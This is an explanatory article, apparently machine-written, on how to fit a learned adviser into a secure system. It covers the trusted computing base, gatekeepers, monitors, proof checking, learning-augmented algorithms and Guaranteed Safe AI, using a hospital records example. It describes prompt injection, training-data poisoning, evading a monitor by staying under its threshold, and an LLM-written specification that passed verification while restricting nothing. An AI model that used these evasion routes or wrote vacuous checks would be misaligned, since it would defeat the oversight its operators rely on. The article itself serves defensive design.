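# Adding a learned adviser to a secure system: trusted computing base, attack surface and gatekeeper designs

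## What has to be trusted, and what a learned adviser changes

Many computer systems contain an adviser, a machine-learned component that makes recommendations. An adviser may suggest whether to grant a request for access, which plan a database should use to answer a query, how to schedule jobs, how to steer a vehicle, or which software tool a language model should call next. The rest of the system may follow the recommendation, check it or ignore it.

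Adding a learned adviser to a secure system can enlarge both its trusted computing base and its attack surface. The trusted computing base, or trusted part, is every component whose failure or compromise could break the system's security policy. The attack surface is every input, interface and channel through which an attacker can influence the system or learn from it. Designers who want to keep the adviser out of the trusted computing base usually place a simpler component between it and the outside world. This may be a gatekeeper, which checks each recommendation against rules before it takes effect, or a monitor, which watches the running system and can hand control to a simpler fallback. Whether this works depends on how the components are connected, and much of the vocabulary for describing those connections is about fifty years old.

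### The trusted part and the reference monitor

A trusted component is one that security depends on, whether or not there is good reason to have confidence in it. Lampson's slides *Security in Distributed Systems* (2005) define the trusted computing base as everything that security depends on, including configuration as well as hardware and software. Lampson advises getting it right and keeping it small. What belongs in the base depends on the policy. If the policy is that only outgoing web traffic may leave a network, Lampson's list starts with the firewall that lets such connections through. A word processor behind the firewall can misbehave without breaking that policy.

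The standard way to keep the list of trusted parts short comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account and proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. These permissions form a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

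Because the check must always be used, any programs that designers exempt from it become "part of the security apparatus" and must also be tamper-proof and small. Anderson applied this rule to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system did work on the program's behalf, such as input and output. If the operating system itself was the reference monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The rule matters for advisers because a large language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read its behaviour off them the way a reviewer reads code.

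*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes the same requirement among its design principles and calls it complete mediation, the name still used. The system must check the authority for every access. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. The reference monitor provides none of these, so they must also be trusted.

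### A hospital records service, before and after

A hospital might run a service that decides who may open which patient's record. A nurse or doctor signs in, names a patient and types a reason. Under fixed rules, the service grants the request if the person is on shift and belongs to the patient's care team, and otherwise refuses. Anderson thought this kind of query system was feasible even on 1972 machines, provided that every reference to the database went through the checker and that users could only submit queries, not run their own programs.

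The rules sometimes give the wrong result, though. A cardiologist called to a ward at night is not on the care-team list, and the service refuses the request. So the hospital trains an adviser on several years of past requests and the verdicts that human reviewers gave on them. The adviser reads the typed reason and the recent notes in the record, then recommends granting or refusing the request. In the simplest arrangement, the service follows every recommendation.

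| | Fixed rules | Adviser decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted part | Rule checker and rules; staff rota and care-team list; sign-in system; database, operating system and hardware; administrators of all these | Sign-in system, database, operating system, hardware and administrators, as before; also the model's weights and standing instructions, past requests and verdicts, training code, the supplier of any ready-made model |
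| Ways to influence the system | Sign-in page; tools for editing rules, rota and list; the personnel system that feeds the rota | Sign-in page and administrators' tools, as before; also the wording of the reason, the text of notes and letters in the record, requests that later become training data, model and library updates |
| Ways to learn from the system | Error messages; response times; stolen backups | All of these; also patterns in the adviser's answers, and any explanation it gives |

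The reason field shows the change best. Under fixed rules, the service stored the reason for auditors, and its wording could not affect the decision. With a learned adviser, the wording is an input to the decision, as are the notes, some of which come from outside the hospital, such as a letter from another clinic or a form that the patient filled in. If the adviser is a language model, it may follow text in such a letter as an instruction, and planting text for that purpose is called prompt injection. Poisoning is a slower attack, in which a member of staff can shape next year's training data by making many harmless-looking requests that reviewers approve with little scrutiny.

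*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists some routes of attack that a hospital could easily overlook. If a model's base model is publicly known, an attacker can develop an attack at leisure on another model built from the same base, then use it against the original target. The guidance also tells operators to log users' queries, consider how much detail the model's output reveals, and track and test any model that keeps learning in service. Attacks also differ in how long they last. Dehghantanha's *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (systems in which a language model plans and calls tools), classes a malicious prompt as lasting for a session and a poisoned document index or memory as persistent. In the hospital, an attacker who gives a deceptive reason gets one record, while one who poisons the training set keeps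 getting records until somebody retrains the model.

### Five ways to connect the adviser

The right-hand column of the table applies in full when the adviser acts directly. The adviser is then like the programs that Anderson's designers exempted from checking, so it must be tamper-proof and possible to analyze completely, but no current technique allows complete analysis of a large learned model.

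A gatekeeper reduces the number of components the hospital has to trust. Suppose it enforces one fixed rule, that only clinical staff on shift may open any record, and the adviser chooses among the requests that pass. The adviser is then outside the trusted computing base for that rule, which can be proved if the gatekeeper checks every access and the rota is correct. The hospital now depends on the gatekeeper, its rule, the rota and the path to the database to enforce the rule. But the hospital's real policy was narrower, allowing access only to staff with a clinical reason. The gatekeeper doesn't check for a reason, so an attacker who gets the adviser to approve everything lets every clinician on shift browse every record. The hospital therefore still has to trust the adviser for the rest of the policy.

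The adviser's explanations can also leak information, even when its decisions are checked. The adviser reads a patient's notes before anyone has settled whether the requester may see them. If a refusal mentions that the patient attends an HIV clinic, it reveals the very information it should protect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, treats this as a matter of information flow, in which the trusted part must check that a response contains nothing the recipient isn't allowed to have, even when the request is valid. The gatekeeper is also exposed to attack by the adviser, because it has to parse whatever the adviser sends. The paper compares it to an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle any call a hostile program makes.

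With a monitor, the adviser runs the service until something looks wrong, and then the fixed rules take over again. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all be trusted, and so must the assumption that the switch happens before the harm. That assumption can be reasonable for a vehicle that still has some distance to spare. It is weak for medical records because nobody can undo a disclosure, and a monitor that reacts to a burst of fifty unusual approvals has already let fifty records out. Attackers can also exploit the monitor by staying just below its threshold, or by tripping it on purpose to leave the hospital with the rules that turn the cardiologist away.

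A person who approves each recommendation becomes a trusted component, and so does whatever decides what that person sees. If the adviser writes the summary on the approval screen, an attacker who can influence the adviser can also influence the approver. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points in any such design because users approve prompts they do not understand, administrators set policies too loosely, and developers put bugs in the checker. Human approval therefore removes the need to trust the adviser only to the extent that the approver has independent information and the time to use it.

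In the mildest connection, the adviser affects only speed. The fixed rules still determine the outcome of every request, and the adviser predicts which records a ward will ask for next and loads them into fast memory. Bad predictions can slow the system but can't change who may read what, so the adviser is outside the trusted part for access control, as long as the fast memory sits behind the same check as the database. Response time may still become a side channel, an unintended path through which information leaks. A requester who sees a record open unusually fast can infer that the adviser predicted the request, perhaps because a colleague opened the record an hour ago. If the policy also requires that emergency staff get a record within a few seconds, an adviser that fills the memory with the wrong records can cause the system to miss that limit.

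The label "advisory" describes the role that designers gave a component, not whether they must trust it. A fairly mechanical test can usually determine that. If an attacker who chose the adviser's output at the worst moment could break the policy, the adviser is part of the trusted computing base for that policy, whatever it is called. The test needs a stated policy, and the answer may differ between confidentiality and availability within one system.

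### Whether the model belongs in the trusted part

Recent work on AI agents gives conflicting answers about whether the model has to be trusted. Dehghantanha defines the trusted computing base as the components whose compromise undermines system security. The list starts with the model's weights and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), followed by the machinery that runs tools, the store of secrets and the index of private documents. In the same passage, however, Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes, and tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

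*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the model outside the trusted computing base, which consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The paper assumes nothing about the model's behaviour or its resistance to manipulation, and the security argument should hold whichever model the operator uses. A well-behaved model reduces the load on these defences, but security must not depend on its good behaviour alone.

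These positions are closer than they look. If the validators catch everything the policy forbids, an attacker who swaps the model's weights still cannot break the policy, so by the survey's own definition the weights don't belong on its list. They belong there only to the extent that the validators leave something to the model's judgement. Deployed agents leave much to the model's judgement, and the survey holds that no single safeguard is reliable against worst-case inputs. The survey's list is probably best read as a description of present systems, and the position paper's as a design target.

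It is hard to keep learned models out of the trusted part of a system. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating-system layer that controls every route from an agent to its model, tools and storage. They state that the agent, its language model and its application code are all outside the trusted part, but acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that two classifiers built on language models are inside it. A "Semantic Firewall" screens the content that reaches the agent, and an "LLM Validator" helps decide which actions may go ahead. Each is a learned guard, a checker that is itself a machine-learned model. An attacker who understands how the firewall classifies text can write text that it misclassifies. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured how well the two classifiers resist attack. They also concede that their trusted part is large, and ask whether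 deterministic checks, together with limits that the operating system enforces, could make the validator unnecessary.

A third arrangement places classifiers outside the trusted computing base by definition. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) excludes language models, retrieval models, summarisers and heuristic classifiers, and treats their outputs as proposals that must pass through deterministic enforcement before they have any effect. However, it allows some policy decisions to depend on a classifier, such as one that rates a document's sensitivity. Enforcement is then deterministic given the classifier's output, but the classifier must still be trusted. If the hospital forbids the export of psychiatric notes and a learned model decides which notes are psychiatric, a wrong label can let a note be exported even when the enforcement code works correctly. The paper's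 boundary is useful for audit and replay, but it marks only where the deterministic code ends, and the hospital's security also depends on the classifier.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the policy as trusted and notes that agents, unlike ordinary applications, need policies that change with the task, which users describe in everyday language. If a language model turns those descriptions into rules, the model must be trusted too, because the gatekeeper will enforce its mistakes. The paper therefore calls for formal verification of generated policies, and it describes matching a policy to its users' intentions as an open research problem. This is less of a problem for the hospital than for most systems, because its staff roles change slowly and people can write the rules by hand.

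### Dependability and trustworthiness

The argument about where to draw the line reflects two views of how to get confidence in a system with learned parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The dependability perspective comes from the engineering of aircraft and other systems where failure kills people. It requires a thorough understanding of how each critical component works. Nobody has that understanding of a learned component, so engineers who take this view try to trust such components as little as possible and put simpler, better understood guards around them. Those who take the "trustworthy" perspective seek assurance for the learned components themselves.

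The demand for understanding comes from the limits of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that tests alone cannot provide very high confidence. Anderson had made a similar observation about "tiger teams", the experts organisations hired to break into their own computers. A break-in proved that the system had a flaw, but if the team failed, the organisation still did not know whether the system was secure.

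Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recast the contrast as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI" and firmly favour the former. In a self-driving car, which has plenty of conventional engineering around its learned parts, they would treat those parts as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the car runs. They consider aligning opaque models intractable. The two-page position paper gives reasons for this judgement but no measurements.

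Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the main difficulty with their own position. A guard that has to know what is on the road needs perception, which is hard to provide without machine learning, so the guard may itself contain a learned model. The difficulty grows as more of the system is learned. When a language model supplies most of the function, checking its work probably takes more AI, although conventional software can check some answers that only AI could have produced. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that both perspectives are necessary and place them at the ends of a continuum. Where a guard must be learned, their 2025 paper calls for it to differ from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable. This still requires a learned component to be trustworthy, but a smaller one.

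The hospital falls somewhere in the middle. Conventional code can check that the cardiologist works there, is on shift and signed in properly. No short rule can decide whether "called to see patient, chest pain" is a true and sufficient reason, and the hospital wanted an adviser to make that judgement. The NCSC guidance says that conventional components can restrict what a model does to the wider system, but that the restriction may also limit the model's usefulness. A gatekeeper that admits only staff on the care-team list keeps the adviser out of the trusted part of the system, but it also denies the cardiologist access again. If the hospital loosens the rule to admit anyone with a plausible reason, it depends on the adviser, or on a learned guard in its place, for every record opened on that basis.

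## What can be proved when the adviser is not trusted

A designer who cannot trust an adviser can still prove things about the system around it. The simplest thing to prove is that ordinary code refuses every request on a short list, whatever the adviser recommends. In the hospital, the list might include any request to open a record from someone off shift. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the adviser completely, but it covers only the requests on the list.

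### Prohibitions that no adviser can override

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, work this proof out for an adviser that handles access requests. For each request the adviser recommends one of five actions: deny, permit, permit with monitoring, permit temporarily, or escalate to a person. The three kinds of permission count as grants. Somebody who has read the access policy writes a list of clauses, each describing requests that the system must never grant. The hard-deny set, H, contains every request that matches at least one clause. The gatekeeper takes a request x and the adviser's recommendation a, and applies this enforcement function:

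- If x is in H, the output is "deny" or "escalate", whichever the clause prescribes.
- If x is not in H, the output is a.

The proof assumes that the gatekeeper's code is correct and runs on every request, and that the gatekeeper receives an accurate description of each one. For any request in H, a clause matches, so the gatekeeper outputs "deny" or "escalate". That branch of the function does not use the adviser's recommendation a, so no value of a can change the result, even if the adviser is poisoned or under an attacker's control. For any request outside H, no clause matches and the gatekeeper passes a through unchanged. The rate of wrongful grants among these requests is therefore the same as it would be without a gatekeeper.

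Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati don't claim this theorem is deep, but its second half matters a lot in practice. They ran the design on E-Document, a public access policy for a document service, with a hard-deny set that they had checked exhaustively against the policy. The set covered 4.2% of possible requests. The adviser alone granted 41% of the requests in the set, and the gatekeeper reduced this to zero. But across all the requests that the policy refuses, wrongful grants fell only from 30.3% to 28.4%, because most of them were outside the set. Adding clauses to the set would stop more of them, but people often write clauses that also forbid legitimate requests.

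The assumption that descriptions are accurate is easy to break. Suppose the gatekeeper misses a fraction ε of the requests in H because an attribute, such as the requester's role, is missing or out of date. It still blocks the rest, so the grant rate within H cannot exceed ε. The rate reaches ε only if the adviser grants every request the gatekeeper misses.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured ε on a synthetic policy of 15 rules that they wrote themselves. With missing attributes, ε was 0.598, meaning the gatekeeper would pass 598 of 1,000 forbidden requests to the adviser. An adviser that approved every request would grant all 598, while the ordinary trained adviser granted about 28. An operator who tested only the ordinary adviser would see a failure rate near 3% and might conclude that the gatekeeper was blocking nearly all forbidden requests.

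Mistakes in the other direction, where the gatekeeper wrongly matches requests outside H, don't cause forbidden grants. When the corrupted inputs made it wrongly match 44% of those requests, the grant rate inside H stayed at zero, but availability fell. A designer can choose between the two errors to some extent, for example by having the gatekeeper refuse any request with a missing attribute.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also set out what an attacker gains by compromising each component:

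| Component | Trusted for the hard-deny guarantee? | What a compromise gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | No | Nothing inside H; its own choice of output outside H |
| Gatekeeper code | Yes | Unlimited grants |
| Hard-deny clauses | Yes | Wrongful denials |
| Store of verified attributes | Yes | Forbidden requests that match no clause (ε above zero) |
| Path from the gatekeeper to the action | Yes | A way round the gatekeeper |
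| Statistical gate | No, only for its own error limit | The error limit no longer holds; H is unaffected |
| Audit log | No, only for the record | Emergency overrides that nobody detects |

The entry for the clauses understates the consequences if the attacker can edit them. Deleting a clause shrinks H, and the adviser then decides the requests that the clause covered.

The statistical gate in the table is an optional check before the gatekeeper. It compares the adviser's score for a new request with the scores of past requests that the policy refuses, and grants the new request only if very few of those scored as high. If new requests resemble the past ones, the gate provably grants at most a chosen share of the requests it should refuse. That limit is an average, so it can hold while particular prohibitions fail. On the synthetic policy, a gate with a 5% limit granted 4.6% of the requests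 in H. Outside H, where the gatekeeper has no effect, a gate with a 1% limit cut wrongful grants from 27.6% to 11.3%. However, on E-Document the gate with a 1% limit refused about 70% of legitimate requests. The limit also no longer holds if an attacker can make requests unlike the past ones.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume without testing that every action passes through the gatekeeper, that a request cannot change between the check and the action, and that nobody can replay an old approval.

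### Proofs that allow the model to do anything

The enforcement function handles one request at a time and keeps no memory. But an agent that reads files and calls tools takes many steps, and what the policy allows at one step may depend on earlier steps. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a similar result for such agents. It verifies the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions, and assumes nothing about the model.

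In their proof, the model is a procedure with no body, declared only to return an action of a certain type, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, must then allow for every value of that type, which programmers call "havoc". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for security that holds whichever model the operator uses, and havoc expresses that requirement mathematically. The proof still holds for a more capable model because it covers every sequence of actions, including those that only a very capable model would find.

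Moon and Varshney first show that in an idealised version of the framework, every possible action from every reachable state has either no effect or an effect that the policy allows. They then show that each step of a detailed model of the framework matches a step of the idealised version with the same action, and that the detailed step obeys the policy whenever the idealised one does. The two versions start in matching states and each step keeps them matched, so by induction the policy holds over a run of any length.

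They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building language-model agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy let the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny accepted every proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software. After that, the operator still has to trust the following:

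- the written policy;
- the mapping between the idealised version, the detailed one and real effects;
- the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the interface;
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The theorem depends most on the third item. If the agent can open a network connection directly, or exploit a bug in the operating system, the theorem does not apply, and Moon and Varshney recommend putting the agent in a sandbox as well. The guarantee also depends on how broad the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run this shell command", the proof can still be valid, but it guarantees little unless the policy can separate safe commands from dangerous ones. A policy of this kind also cannot stop an agent from sending a false message through an approved tool, because the action's type and arguments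 do not show whether the message is true.

Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications and proofs. One test agent had a kind of effect that their specification template had no field for, and in one configuration the model left the nearest field empty. A condition of the form "every recorded item is allowed" is true when the software records nothing, so Dafny accepted it, as did three further checks designed to catch weak specifications. The proof was valid but did not restrict that effect.

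### Searching for a proof and checking one

In these designs the adviser supplies only a recommendation, but a designer can also require it to supply a certificate, which is evidence that a small program can check. This suits problems where finding an answer is much harder than verifying it. Somebody who wants to show that 8,051 is not prime may have to try many divisors, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of who found them or how.

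Certificates could help when the care-team rule denies the hospital's cardiologist access at night. The adviser could search the ward's messages for a signed request that names the cardiologist and the patient. A short program would then verify the signature, the names and the time before opening the record. If the adviser finds nothing or supplies a forgery, the program refuses access. The hospital has to trust the program, the signing keys and the people who sign, but not the adviser, even though the adviser does the difficult work. The scheme works only if somebody has signed a request.

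Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs, so people can rely on a proof without understanding it or the system it concerns. The clearest success is in mathematics. An AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker's core program, its kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. AI systems have progressed from Olympiad problems to research mathematics this way, and readers of the results don't have to trust the systems that wrote them. Checkers do sometimes have flaws, so the kernel belongs in the trusted computing base.

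Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A theorem's statement is often short enough for experts to read and agree on, it does not describe a changing environment, and a rejected proof wastes only computing time. The kernel's check is also hard to game. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple says that code that passes a set of tests may fail on other inputs, whereas a proof must cover all of them.

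Researchers are extending the method to controllers for physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme at ARIA, gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is rather like stored energy, and it falls at every step until the system reaches its target. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap between the actual and desired temperature at each step. The square of the gap then falls to a quarter each time, which proves that the temperature approaches the target. Nobody may be able to write such a function by hand for a neural controller, but another neural network can learn a candidate, and a checker can test whether it has the required property across the whole range of states.

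The proof then holds for the equations that describe the heating system, and it is worth little if they are wrong. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper on checking proofs while a system runs, likewise notes that its own method of checking a step does not make the specification legitimate or show that the proof's assumptions about the environment are true. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving, so the programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

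### Bounding the cost of bad advice

In some decisions, every option is safe but some may be wasteful, as when a data centre chooses whether to rent or buy a server. Designers can prove a limit on how much waste bad advice can cause in such decisions, even when they know nothing about where the advice came from.

The standard example is the rent-or-buy problem, usually described with skis. Renting costs 1 a day, buying costs b, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew this would buy on the first day if the season would last at least b days, and otherwise rent throughout. Theorists judge a rule by its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio between what a skier following the rule pays and what a skier with perfect foresight would pay. Without advice, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and then buy. If b is 100 and the season is long,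 the skier pays 99 in rent and 100 for the skis, a total of 199 instead of 100. The ratio never exceeds 2, and choosing the day of purchase at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers it to about 1.58 on average.

Now an adviser predicts the length of the season. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) first analyzes a skier who always follows the prediction. If the prediction is right, the ratio is 1. If the adviser predicts a short season and the skier rents for 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 when 100 would have been enough, and the ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

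Their remedy lets the prediction change the day of purchase, but the skier still buys eventually if the season lasts long enough. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the adviser. If the adviser predicts at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day λb; otherwise, at the start of day b/λ. Take b = 100 and λ = 0.5. When the adviser predicts a long season, the skier buys on day 50 and has then paid 149. If the season is long, buying at the outset would have cost 100, so the ratio is 1.49. If the season ends that same day, renting would have cost 50, so the ratio is 2.98. When the adviser predicts a short season, the skier buys on day 200 if the season lasts that long, and pays at most 299 where 100 would have been enough. In general, the ratio is at most 1 + λ when the advice is correct and at most 1 + 1/λ whatever the advice.

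| Rule | Limit with correct advice | Limit with the worst possible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore advice, fixed purchase day | 2 | 2 |
| Ignore advice, random purchase day | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Obey the advice | 1 | None |
| λ = 0.5, fixed purchase day | 1.5 | 3 |
| λ = 0.2, fixed purchase day | 1.2 | 6 |
| λ = 0.5, random purchase day (b = 100) | 1.27 | 2.61 |

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the standard terms in their survey of this field, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. Consistency is the ratio when the prediction is exact, and robustness is the largest ratio over all predictions. Smoothness means that the ratio is bounded by a function of the prediction error, so slightly wrong advice need not do as much harm as very wrong advice. For the fixed-day rule, Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT), where η is the prediction error and OPT is the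 cost with perfect foresight. In a long season with b = 100, λ = 0.5 and a prediction that is off by 10 days, this bound is 1.7. However, *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites work showing that some existing algorithms lose much of their performance after a small prediction error.

The robustness figure is the one that matters for security because it holds whatever the adviser predicts, even when an attacker chooses every prediction. With λ = 0.5, using the adviser lets an attacker raise the worst case from 2 to 3, but no further. Whether the adviser is worth that risk depends on how often its advice is right, which the theorem does not establish.

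Theorists usually prove these bounds by hand, which leaves room for error. The 2018 conference version of Kumar and colleagues' paper gave a robustness formula for the random rule that was slightly too strong. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeated the formula before Kumar and colleagues corrected it. The difference is small, 2.58 against 2.61 in the table's last row, but a proof checker would have rejected the original argument.

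The bounds also don't cover a whole working system. Zhao and colleagues point out that the bounds usually leave out the resources needed to run and retrain the predictor, and that bounds for separate components don't automatically combine into a bound for a system in which those components share computing power or fail together. When a language model supplies a number of days, the robustness bound covers it like any other prediction, but if the model supplies free text, such as a proposed fallback policy, somebody must first define what counts as an error and then prove a new theorem.

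In the hospital, this kind of guarantee suits the adviser that loads records into fast memory, where a bad prediction causes a delay. It doesn't suit decisions about who may read a record, because the harm from a disclosure can't be expressed as a finite multiple of the harm from a delay.

### A complex channel and a simple one

Prohibitions and cost limits hold on every occasion. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft usually need a different kind of claim, that a dangerous failure is very improbable, and they often support it with two separate systems, called channels. The channels' failure rates can be multiplied only if the channels fail independently. In that case, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million.

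Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why that calculation is wrong for two ordinary channels. Some demands are harder than others. If one channel has failed, the demand was probably hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments with independently written programs have confirmed that their failures tend to coincide.

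Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which probabilities can legitimately be multiplied. The system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no design faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design is perfect.

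Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, so a hard demand cannot make it more likely. Given the values of pA and pB, the two events are therefore independent, and the bound is pA × pB. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, for example, the probability of system failure on a random demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

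The independence holds only once pA and pB are known, and nobody knows them exactly. An assessor's beliefs about the two may be correlated, since an engineering team that misunderstood the plant may have got both channels wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the team was good, with pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.001, or poor, with pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.019. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the expected product is about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly double the 1 in 100,000 obtained by multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three parameters are enough for a cautious bound. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the argument to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", where the dependence between beliefs remains a problem.

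A learned adviser paired with a simple gatekeeper or fallback has the same structure, which the Simplex design for controllers also uses. But an attacker's demands are not random, which changes the calculation. An attacker who can find inputs that defeat the adviser effectively raises pA to 1. The bound is then pB, the chance that the simple channel has a fault for the attacker to look for. In this example pB is 1 in 100, and more testing of the adviser cannot reduce it.

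The argument also depends on keeping B simple and its inputs separate from the adviser's. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident that began with faulty processing of sensor data, a function that had no diverse backup. If the hospital's adviser and gatekeeper both read the same wrong rota, having two components does not help. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a learned sensor inside a monitoring system but keeps machine learning out of the guards themselves, because it might make their behaviour impossible to verify. A learned guard may fail less often than the adviser, but nobody can plausibly claim that it is perfect, and without that claim the multiplication is not valid.

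When either of two channels can shut down the reactor, missed shutdowns become rarer but unnecessary ones become more common. Littlewood and Rushby therefore analyse the two kinds of failure separately before combining them.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI gatekeeper

Each of these proofs concerns a narrow property, such as a list of forbidden requests or the cost of skis. Dalrymple and colleagues propose gatekeepers for much broader properties, such as a guarantee that an AI system will not cause a certain kind of harm. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is their name for a family of designs with three parts:

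- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

Unlike an access-control gatekeeper, this approach uses a world model. A rule about inputs and outputs is enough to forbid a command, but a rule about harm requires predicting what the command will do. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because the proof may concern its output rather than its inner workings.

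The difficulty varies widely between applications. For a system that translates C programs into Rust, the specification is roughly that the two programs behave alike, and the world model need only describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis system, Dalrymple and colleagues list human physiology, disease and environmental causes of illness as things to model. They also suggest nearer goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

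The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and small errors build up. If the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safe behaviour supports about 90% confidence in the real outcome over 100 steps, but only about 37% over 1,000 steps. The paper gives the formula as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of error per step and n is the number of steps.

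Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that weak knowledge produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is their reply to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Human behaviour is the hardest part, and they suggest that the model should allow a set of possible behaviours, with the verifier checking all of them. This is the havoc technique again, applied to people, and it is sound, but a verifier that allows for everything people might do may be able to approve few actions.

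They also argue that an AI system that could carry out elaborate harmful plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm in every case the specification covers. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that these beliefs are at least explicit in a formal model. This helps an auditor, but the beliefs may still be false.

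Another objection is that nobody has a precise definition of harm to use in the specification. A measurable stand-in may work well until a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but answer that other approaches also require a definition of what is wanted, and that AI can help to propose and criticise definitions. They add that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even if they cannot define correct behaviour for the component that recognises pedestrians.

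A third difficulty is labour, since formal proofs have traditionally taken experts a great deal of time. The 2024 paper suggested that AI could learn to do most of this work, and the progress of AI in formal mathematics has made that much more plausible. That progress helps less with the other two parts. If a learned model describes the world, or a neural network decides what counts as harm, that component becomes part of what must be trusted, and a valid proof will not catch its errors. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator reaches only level 1, which they consider too weak for a high-assurance guarantee. Level 3 requires experts to audit the model fully.

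Research on learned models that people can also verify is at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes agents that learn a model to predict their surroundings and build a simpler symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. The paper cites methods that measure how far the symbolic version departs from the learned model, but these don't address the gap between the learned model and the world.

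### Where the programme stands in 2026

The main attempt to build such a gatekeeper is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

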